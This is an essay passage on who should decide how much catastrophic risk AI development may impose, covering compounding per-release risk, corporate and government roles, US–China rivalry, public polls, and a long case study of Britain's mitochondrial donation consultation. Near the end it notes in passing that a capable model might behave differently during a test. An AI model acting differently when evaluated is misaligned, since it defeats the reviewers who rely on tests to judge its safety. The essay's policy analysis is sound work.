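Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole. A company that treated it as an acceptable risk for each new model would be accepting far more. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ:

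| Releases | Chance that a catastrophe has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

If each release carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe would become more likely than not with the 35th release. Four companies that each released three models a year would reach 35 releases within three years. To keep the total risk of those releases at 2%, the risk of each would have to be about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

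The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a common training method makes every model deadly, and otherwise all are safe. If the first model would reveal the problem, releasing 34 more adds no risk. But a method that works on one model may fail on a more capable one, so earlier safe releases don't prove that the next will be safe.

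### Expertise and speed

The first argument for letting companies decide is that their researchers can study unreleased models and see problems that an official would miss. But researchers can know a great deal about a model without knowing how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Pachocki himself said in September that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, well enough to keep going at full speed.

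This ignorance is also a problem for government testing. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, passing a test is weak grounds for releasing a model, whoever runs the test. A general limit on capabilities would depend less on judging each model correctly, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

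Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Amodei illustrated the difference in June with Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. But he used the story to argue for more regulation, writing that the policies Anthropic had supported until then, such as requiring companies to disclose information, "are not enough" (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted mandatory testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

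An agency with standing powers wouldn't need a new law for each model. Speed is therefore a good reason for parliaments to delegate technical decisions, but not a reason to delegate them to the companies that profit from the result.

### The argument from rivals

Anthropic has long defended its existence by arguing that someone will build powerful AI anyway. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" that having safety-focused developers at the frontier is better than leaving the frontier to others.

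The argument can be correct. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and its only rival would have a 20% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%.

But a new competitor gives both companies a reason to hurry. If haste makes each more than a third more dangerous, the total risk rises above 20%, and the careful company has made everyone less safe by joining. The argument also fails if the company is wrong about being more careful. Häggström writes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. Each group had a reason to think it would do better than the others, and the result was four competitors.

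OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. It said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it couldn't tell whether other companies followed comparable standards. This supports the claim that a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. But Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day, and two months after OpenAI's pause, Anthropic delayed its own training. This is some evidence that rivals sometimes follow a company that becomes more careful, at least when they give up little by doing so.

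A long delay would be much harder for one company. Gan's plan for doing safety work first allows each stage of AI development to arrive up to 12 months late. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that used the full 12 months alone would probably lose its lead. Its careful work might then have little influence on the most dangerous systems.

All this gives companies a reason to seek rules that bind everyone. A company that says it is racing only because others are should welcome a law that stops all of them. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, recommends that developers follow principles that limit the damage if their view turns out to be wrong and help them tell whether racing is the best course or "a hubristic self-delusion". Supporting a binding limit fits this advice, because the limit would protect people even if a company has overestimated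 its own safety.

### A risk that depends on the developer

Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on what developers and societies do. In November he objected to the idea of a fixed probability, writing that people sometimes imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks careful training, safeguards against misuse, and a willingness to hold back a model can make the risk "very small".

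He is right that this affects the calculation. If the risk starts at 2% and falls by 10% with each release, the total risk never exceeds about 18%. If it halves with each release, the total stays below 4%. But if more capable models are harder to control and the risk grows by 10% with each release, catastrophe becomes more likely than not by the 16th.

Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts, but doesn't argue, that careful work can make AI safe. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't explain how it would find out. That is a serious gap, since the tests might miss the problem. According to Häggström, Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023. Readers need to know what has changed since then to understand why the risk should now be very small.

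Amodei also believes in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to the others. He tells new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz agrees that this can work, but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which makes others race too. He also considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field, which gives Anthropic more influence over safety, also speeds the field up.

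If the risk does depend on how developers behave, the public has a stronger reason to want a say, because people can reasonably tell developers not to take a dangerous step, even though they could do little about a risk that arose by chance.

### Companies that sell shares

In 2017 Altman said OpenAI was a non-profit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this in arguing that the non-profit should keep control. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public.

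Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most on record. In the video for prospective shareholders, Amodei had predicted that several major diseases would end within a decade. Before the shares began trading, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would need to balance safety against commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.com. It released new versions of its most capable models the same month.

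The conflict of interest does not always favour speed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a new share is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise shows that a short delay need not frighten them. An agreement to slow down could benefit the leading companies by making it harder for others to catch up, so governments have reason to examine such an agreement carefully before exempting it from competition law.

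Shareholders can also lose no more than the money they invested, while people with no shares could lose their lives. If a company worth a trillion dollars caused ten trillion dollars of damage, it couldn't pay for most of it. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. That would help with smaller disasters, but the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company take full account of harm it could never pay for.

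Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and points out that Amodei called for regulation long before he could influence it. But good rules shouldn't depend on guessing a chief executive's motives. Even a sincere person can underestimate a risk when his company has a lot to gain from taking it.

### Whether governments should decide

Trump's refusal to slow AI has a kind of authority that Amodei's wish to slow it lacks, because voters elected Trump and nobody outside Anthropic and its investors chose Amodei. This is true even if Amodei is right about the danger. But a president has to act within the law, and Congress can change the law. Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027.

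Trump's claim that a strong president is the only safeguard is weaker than his claim to have the right to decide. On Estlund's view, a decision binds people who disagree because of the process behind it, and confidence in one person's intelligence is not a process. Relying on one person's judgment also makes the rules unstable. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that imposed requirements on AI developers. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary review of models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Amodei said testing should be mandatory, Axios reported.

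Governments can also force a company to stop, which its rivals cannot do. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, officials found a way around its safeguards and asked the company to withdraw it. Amodei refused, saying the flaw was limited and no developer could make a model completely resistant to such attacks. The Commerce Department then blocked foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both off the market entirely, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian report based on Politico's. Within weeks Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026).

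The episode shows that a government can act within weeks when it wants to. It also shows the danger of acting without agreed criteria. Neither the company nor the patients who might have benefited from its models could know in advance what would lead to a ban. Both sides later accepted that the state had no clear way to assess such a flaw, and they began to write common standards only after the episode.

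#### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Critics with opposing views accuse Anthropic of seeking this. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that the company was using fear to obtain rules that suited it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed and thought its leaders' worries were real.

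The details of Anthropic's June proposal also weaken Sacks's argument. The rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would burden Anthropic and its largest competitors, but not small firms.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, makes the opposite charge, that Anthropic wants to avoid strong rules. He welcomed the November essay but noted that the only federal bill the company had supported was a draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. This seems weaker than the agency Amodei had called for in June. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied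 that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the part on state laws. Mowshowitz quotes this defence and finds it inadequate in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Bullock proposes a fair test in which someone writes the bill that Amodei's essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. Until then, the company's lobbying is better evidence of what it will accept than its essays are.

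#### Rivalry between countries

Trump's main argument repeats the argument from rivals, but the rival is China instead of another company. Amodei partly agrees. He says stopping AI development is undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

A six-week delay would hardly threaten the American lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. But he also wants an extra year or two for safety research, which is at least as long as the whole lead. Chinese companies could overtake American ones before that research was finished, unless China also slows down or very effective export controls lengthen the lead. Those controls, however, may make China less willing to slow down.

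Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei thinks it has. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. Winning the race would not protect the winner from losing control of AI, but slowing down could increase the danger of Chinese domination. Much of the disagreement between Trump and the people he calls negative forces is about which of these dangers is more likely.

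#### People in other countries

As with the flu experiments, the American government has no mandate from most of the people at risk. The June restrictions made the problem worse in one respect, because they initially shut foreigners out of the models' benefits while leaving them exposed to the risk of a worldwide accident starting in the United States.

As with virus research, a government can defend restricting a dangerous system more easily than allowing it. People in other countries who miss out on a cure because of the restriction can try to develop it themselves, but they may have no protection against harm from a system the government allowed.

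### What an international body would add

An international body would be most useful for checking that everyone is keeping to an agreement. OpenAI can't tell what its rivals are doing, and the United States and China have the same problem on a larger scale. Inspectors who reported to both governments could make a slowdown less risky, because neither would have to rely on the other's word. The incident hotline does less, since a country can choose what to report and will usually report it after something has gone wrong.

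Inspection would be difficult. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors may not be able to tell what the computers inside are doing. Better software also lets developers do more with fewer computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency can count uranium and plutonium when it inspects nuclear sites, but North Korea still left the treaty that required inspections and built nuclear weapons.

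An international body could also give a voice to countries that build no frontier AI but bear the risk. But it would represent governments, some of which do not answer to their own people. Giving every country a veto would give any one government too much power, while letting only the United States and China decide would leave everyone else without a say. The body could avoid some of these problems by setting a limit through a large majority vote and guaranteeing all its members access to medicines developed with permitted systems.

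Only an agreement that covers every major developer can limit the total risk. A company can keep the risk from its own releases below 1 in 1,700, and a government can require this of every company in its territory, but neither can stop a developer elsewhere from taking a 2% risk with everyone's lives.

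## Putting the decision to the public: mitochondrial donation in Britain and opinion on AI

A government can also ask its people before it accepts a risk on their behalf. Britain spent more than four years consulting scientists, ethicists and the public about mitochondrial donation, which helps women avoid passing on an inherited disease. In 2015 Britain became the first country to legalise the treatment, although nobody can be sure that it is safe for the women's children or later descendants, who have no say in it.

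### A treatment that descendants inherit

Mitochondria are small structures that produce a cell's energy. They have a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Newcastle Hospitals, whose doctors helped pioneer mitochondrial donation, reports that about one child in 5,000 has faults in this DNA that can cause devastating and incurable disease, especially of the heart, muscles and brain.

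Newcastle's method uses two fertilised eggs, one from the mother and one from a donor. Researchers remove the nuclear DNA, which contains nearly all of a person's genes, from the donor's egg and replace it with the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child inherits traits such as hair colour and height from her parents, but most of her mitochondria come from the donor.

The treatment also carries over some of the mother's faulty mitochondria. In *Sharpening the cutting edge*, Haimes and Taylor (2017) describe scientists' fears that these could multiply faster than the healthy ones and cause the disease, or that the donor's mitochondria might not work well with the parents' genes. Only girls could pass any harm to their own children, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. Haimes and Taylor write that the treatment could affect the whole human species, which seems exaggerated because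 few women need it and any harm would stay among descendants in the female line.

The child can't agree to the treatment as her parents can. It is also hard to say the treatment wrongs her, because without it her parents would have had a different child or none. On a person-affecting view, she has lost nothing unless her life is so bad that never existing would have been better. Many people still think doctors owe a future child reasonable care, whoever that child turns out to be.

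### How Britain decided

Britain's 1990 law on embryos made the treatment illegal. *Research into Policy*, a history of the decision, explains that in 2008 Parliament gave itself a way to allow it later by approving regulations, without passing a new act. In 2010 the government received a request to use that power. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, then set up an independent scientific panel that reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014.

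Each time, the panel concluded that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe. Haimes and Taylor object that stronger evidence was needed for a change that later generations would inherit, especially when women had other ways to have a healthy child, such as using a donor's egg with all its DNA.

In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, concluded that mitochondrial donation would be ethical for affected families if it proved safe and effective enough and if they received proper information and support (summarised in its *More on mitochondria*).

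That year the HFEA also ran a public consultation in five parts, at a cost of £220,000. Participedia, a website about public participation, gives the results:

| Part | Who took part | Overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops in three cities | About 90 people chosen to reflect the public | In favour, with conditions |
| Survey | 979 people, interviewed face to face | In favour |
| Public meetings | 92 people who chose to attend | In favour |
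| Open questionnaire | 1,836 people and groups who chose to respond | Slightly against |
| Focus group | 7 people affected by the disease | In favour |

The workshops gave people the most time to think. Each group of about 30 met for two five-hour sessions. A scientist answered questions at the first session and a bioethicist at the second, where participants voted three times during the discussion. The conditions they set included strict regulation, counselling for parents, free access through the National Health Service, and a fuller assessment of safety.

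The government published draft regulations in 2014 and consulted again. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved them by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The regulations came into force that October, according to *The ethical challenges of the clinical introduction of mitochondrial replacement techniques*. A clinic still needs a licence to offer the treatment, and an HFEA committee must approve each patient. Newcastle's clinic received the first licence in 2017.

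### What the wait cost

In September 2014 the MP Tim Loughton told the Commons that 6,500 children would inherit mitochondrial diseases for every year of delay, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st September 2014* (2014). He had probably misread the government's estimate, in Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria replacement* (2013), that one baby in 6,500 is affected. Britain had about 780,000 births in 2014, so the estimate implies about 120 affected babies a year. Loughton's figure was more than 50 times too high.

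The treatment could not have helped all of those families, because some forms of the disease come from nuclear DNA. Researchers at Newcastle estimated that about 150 births a year were to women at risk of passing on faulty mitochondrial DNA, but few of these women have had the treatment. In the eight years after the first licence, the treatment led to eight births. If it had started three years earlier and continued at the same rate, it would have led to about three more.

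Even that may overstate how much the consultation delayed treatment, because the science was not ready. In 2012 the researchers thought they might be able to offer the treatment within two years. But Newcastle published its first pre-clinical studies of the method in 2016, after the law had changed, and warned that the method might not always prevent disease. Laboratory work continued during the public debate, so the debate probably caused little of the delay.

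Viscount Ridley told the Lords about Claire Wright, who was 40 and had lost a son to mitochondrial disease. For a woman of that age, waiting another two years could mean losing her last chance to have a child.

### Whether officials steered the consultation

In 2013 the HFEA advised the government that there was broad support for mitochondrial donation. David King of Human Genetics Alert, a group that opposed it, called the consultation "utterly biased and inadequate" and said that most responses had been against the techniques. That was true of the open questionnaire, but open questionnaires attract people with strong views, so the survey of 979 people is better evidence of what the public thought.

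In *Evaluation of the project*, which the consultation's sponsors commissioned, Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) judged the whole exercise a success but thought the survey's questions needed more careful wording and ordering. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Majority of UK Women Oppose Legalizing the Creation of "3-Person Embryos"* reports a different poll with the opposite result.

The second consultation, in 2014, caused a similar dispute. Of 1,857 responses, 1,152 opposed the regulations and 700 supported them, yet the health department told the BBC that the review had been "broadly supportive". According to Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondrial Replacement (Public Safety) Debate* (2014), an MP asked how those numbers could amount to support. The department had some basis for its claim, since the UK government's *Serious mitochondrial disease* reports that most people who commented on the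 detailed rules were positive about them. But four out of five respondents said only whether they supported or opposed the treatment in principle, so the department was describing a small minority of the replies.

The most damaging criticism came from Chan (2015), who supports the treatment. Chan writes in *A bioethics for all seasons* that the consultation reports played down the importance of mitochondrial DNA, and that comments by people involved suggest this was deliberate. They feared that talk of "three-parent babies" would turn the public against the treatment. The same fear influenced the decision to keep donors anonymous, so people conceived this way can't find out who their donor was.

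Chan thinks imperfect reasoning may be justified if it leads to a better policy. That defends the policy, but such reasoning makes the consultation weaker evidence that people accepted the risk, because they needed a fair account of what they were accepting. The damage was limited because the phrase "three-parent babies" dominated the news coverage anyway and opponents could put their case in Parliament before the votes.

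### The first eight babies

In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, four of them girls. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) describes all eight as healthy at birth. Tests found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in five babies. In the other three, between 5% and 20% of the mitochondrial DNA was faulty, well below the 80% at which symptoms appear. Three babies had early health problems, including one with an abnormal heart rhythm, but the doctors don't think the treatment caused them.

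Eight children are too few to rule out even a fairly common problem. If the treatment seriously harmed one child in ten, there would be a 43% chance that all eight would be unharmed. The doctors will offer check-ups until the age of five, so the check-ups can't detect diseases that begin in adulthood or any effect on the girls' own children. In 2026 some scientists and ethicists were reconsidering the treatment's risks and benefits, according to UA.News' *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks*. One of them, Bert Smeets of Maastricht University, warned that people may wrongly regard it as completely safe.

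The public learned little about the results for years. By July 2025 the HFEA had approved treatment for 35 patients and published each decision. But Scientific American reports that few details about the children's health were available when a newspaper revealed the first births in 2023. People who had supported the treatment provided it was well regulated could not easily judge whether it was working.

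### America's budget clause

In the United States, Congress blocked the treatment without a comparable public debate. Since late 2015, a clause in the law that funds the FDA has prevented the agency from considering any trial that would create embryos with heritable genetic changes. The clause kept the FDA from acting on advice it had requested from the National Academies, whose committee concluded in 2016 that cautious trials could be ethical if doctors began with male embryos to protect later generations.

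Voters elect Congress, so it had the right to forbid the treatment. But the clause also stops the regulator from examining evidence that might persuade Congress to change its mind. And it does not stop Americans from getting the treatment abroad. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the first birth from a related technique, after transferring the embryo to the mother in Mexico.

### When everyone has a veto

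Women in Britain, where mitochondrial donation is legal, can refuse it, but nobody can refuse a society-wide risk. Häggström uses an argument by Hansson to explain why medical consent doesn't extend to such risks. No large project could go ahead if every affected person had a veto, but without that veto Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

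If a project needs everyone's consent, the number of people matters more than how reasonable they are. If only one person in a million would refuse a certain risk, a village of 1,000 people would almost certainly agree unanimously, but among eight billion people about 8,000 would refuse, and any one of them could stop the project.

People who are already dying could also fairly claim a veto over delay, and then both going ahead and waiting would be forbidden.

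Häggström would rely on elections instead. There are several ways to seek a whole society's consent, and each leaves somebody out.

#### Majority vote

Losing a vote is tolerable in large part because the losers can try to reverse the decision at the next election. They can't do that if the decision leads to extinction, so there is a good case for requiring much more than a bare majority before accepting such a risk. But the larger the majority required, the easier it is for a minority to keep a cure from patients.

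Voting also gives every voter the same weight, however much they have at stake. Newcastle's researchers estimated that about 2,500 British women could pass on faulty mitochondrial DNA. These women were too few to win a vote on their own, and got their treatment because other people sympathised with them. Children, future generations and foreigners have no vote, though foreigners make up most of the people exposed to a worldwide risk.

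#### Hypothetical consent

Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if they understood the facts and thought about them fairly. This approach can include children, foreigners and people not yet born, because nobody has to consult them. The ex ante reasoning about Frick's vaccines took this approach.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. It would not have helped the surgeon in *Mohr v. Williams* to say that his patient would have agreed if she had been awake. Hypothetical consent is useful for testing whether a risk is fair to each person, but it doesn't give anyone permission to impose that risk.

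It also gives no single answer about AI, so someone would still have to choose whose preference to follow. A dying patient would not want to wait, but future people probably would, since they will get the cures anyway if humanity survives.

#### A say for everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who can vote. To avoid the circularity, the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Goodin concluded that almost everybody in the world should have a say in almost everything.

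That sounds absurd for a British fertility law, but much less so for superintelligence, which would affect everyone on any view. The obstacle is practical, because there is no world electorate and many governments don't let their own people vote freely. Even a world vote would leave out future people, and adults would have to vote on behalf of children. Giving more votes to people with more at stake would help the sick, but a young person with 60 years to lose could claim extra votes too.

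#### Lay assemblies

A small group of ordinary people can study the evidence in a way that a whole electorate can't, as the residents on the Cambridge review board did in 1976. France uses a citizens' jury, along with surveys and public debates, to advise its parliament on genetic technologies, according to *Governing with public engagement*. Assemblies can also be international, as in 2021, when organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery for a Global Assembly on climate change.

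Patients can speak to an assembly directly, so a few people with a great deal to lose may have more influence there than in an election. Members can also hear from someone whose job is to argue for children or future generations. But the other eight billion people did not choose the members, so an assembly has no authority of its own to accept a risk for them. Its organisers also choose the question and the experts. Watermeyer and Rowe found some apathy among participants at the British workshop in Cardiff, who doubted that their views would affect the decision. An elected legislature could give participants better reason to take part by promising to vote on an assembly's recommendations or explain publicly why it rejected them.

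### What people say about AI

Surveys show that many people like the idea of medical AI but worry about AI in general. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only one in ten was more excited than concerned. Yet about two-thirds thought AI should play at least a small part in developing new medicines.

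Gallup came closer to asking about the choice between speed and safety in a survey of about 3,100 American adults that spring. It asked whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Four in five preferred to keep the rules.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group where Emilia Javorsky works, polled about 2,000 American adults. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) reports that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The other 95% include anyone who was unsure or wanted only modest rules, though the institute's president, Max Tegmark,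 took the result to mean that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

A government cannot learn from these results how long a delay to a cure people would accept, or how large a reduction in risk they would want in return. A more useful survey would combine the two in one question. Researchers could ask one group whether they would accept a year's delay that led to three million deaths if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 5% to 4%, and ask a similar group about a cut from 0.05% to 0.04%. The first cut would save an average of about 82 million lives and the second about 820,000, so anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths should accept the delay in the first case and reject it in the second. If both groups gave the same answer, the survey would be measuring their general attitude to AI and not their view of this choice.

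Longer discussions would give people time to understand such numbers. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI policy. In 2023 Meta and Stanford researchers held a forum with about 1,500 people in four countries, but asked them how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build much more powerful systems.

### Why a poll is not consent

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 people in the United States about AI. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the institute, said that it had asked humanity whether AI developers' plans were acceptable, and that the developers had not. But the people polled can't accept or refuse a risk for anyone else. Unlike a patient consenting to surgery, they also can't ask questions, change their minds or stop the work by saying no, and people in the minority face the risk anyway.

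People's answers can also change as they learn more. Haimes and Taylor quote the HFEA's finding that support for mitochondrial donation dipped when the scientific evidence was less clear. Experts on AI disagree about the size of the risk far more than the scientists on the HFEA's panel did, so any majority for or against faster AI may be unstable. A government can still learn from a poll that its policy lacks support, which is a good reason to hold a proper debate.

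### Making superintelligence conditional on public support

The institute released its poll with a statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the statement's backers also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. It gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Like the people who answered Britain's open questionnaire, the signatories chose to take part, so their number is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

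Requiring both conditions is sensible, because scientists can't give permission on the public's behalf and public enthusiasm doesn't make a system safe. But the statement doesn't specify how many scientists have to agree, which countries' publics count, or who would decide that the conditions had been met. If a handful of scientists could prevent a consensus, they would have something close to a veto. If strong support in the United States were enough, people in other countries would face the risks without having a say, as the people of Rotterdam did during the flu experiments.

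The two conditions also apply only to going ahead, so patients could fairly ask whether a ban that might last for decades needs public support too. The signatories' best answer is that a ban would not cover narrow medical tools, which several of them want developed further. The strength of that answer depends on whether such tools can find most of the cures, as the signatories believe.

### What AI policy could borrow from Britain

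The statement asks for a process similar to Britain's, which kept a ban in place until scientists had reported and the public had had its say. Parliament's most useful step came in 2008, when it created a way to lift the ban, seven years before it did so. A law on AI could similarly forbid systems above a certain level of capability, and let the legislature permit them by a simple vote after an independent scientific review. The public debate could then happen before anyone was ready to build such a system, when it would delay patients' treatment very little. The law would also bind companies that had not signed the White House accord.

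Ordinary people can reach a view within months. The British workshops took ten hours per group, and the Cambridge board reported in about four months. A permanent assembly whose members already knew the subject might be able to consider a new model within Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The whole British process took more than four years, much longer than the American lead over China, so repeating it for each model would be far too slow.

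An independent scientific panel could also review AI, although its task would be harder. The HFEA's experts could look at animal studies and embryos in a laboratory. Reviewers of an AI system would need access to unreleased models, and a capable model might behave differently during a test.

Case-by-case approval would not work for the largest risks. The Newcastle clinic treats one woman at a time, with her agreement, and the HFEA could suspend the treatment if the first children became seriously ill. A government that licensed an uncontrollable superintelligence would expose everyone from the start, and might have no chance to learn from the first bad result. Case-by-case approval makes more sense for deciding which scientists may use a model's advanced biology features, because a mistake about one applicant need not affect the others.

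One parliament could not settle the matter for AI either. Australia has followed Britain in legalising mitochondrial donation, but the United States remains free to forbid it, and British families bear nearly all the risk of Britain's decision. If Britain permitted a dangerous AI system, a fair British procedure would not justify the risk to people in India or Brazil. Their countries could hold assemblies at the same time, with the same question and evidence, and a treaty could forbid the system unless a large majority of the participating countries approved it. Some people would still face a risk they had voted against, but far fewer would face one their country had not been consulted about.
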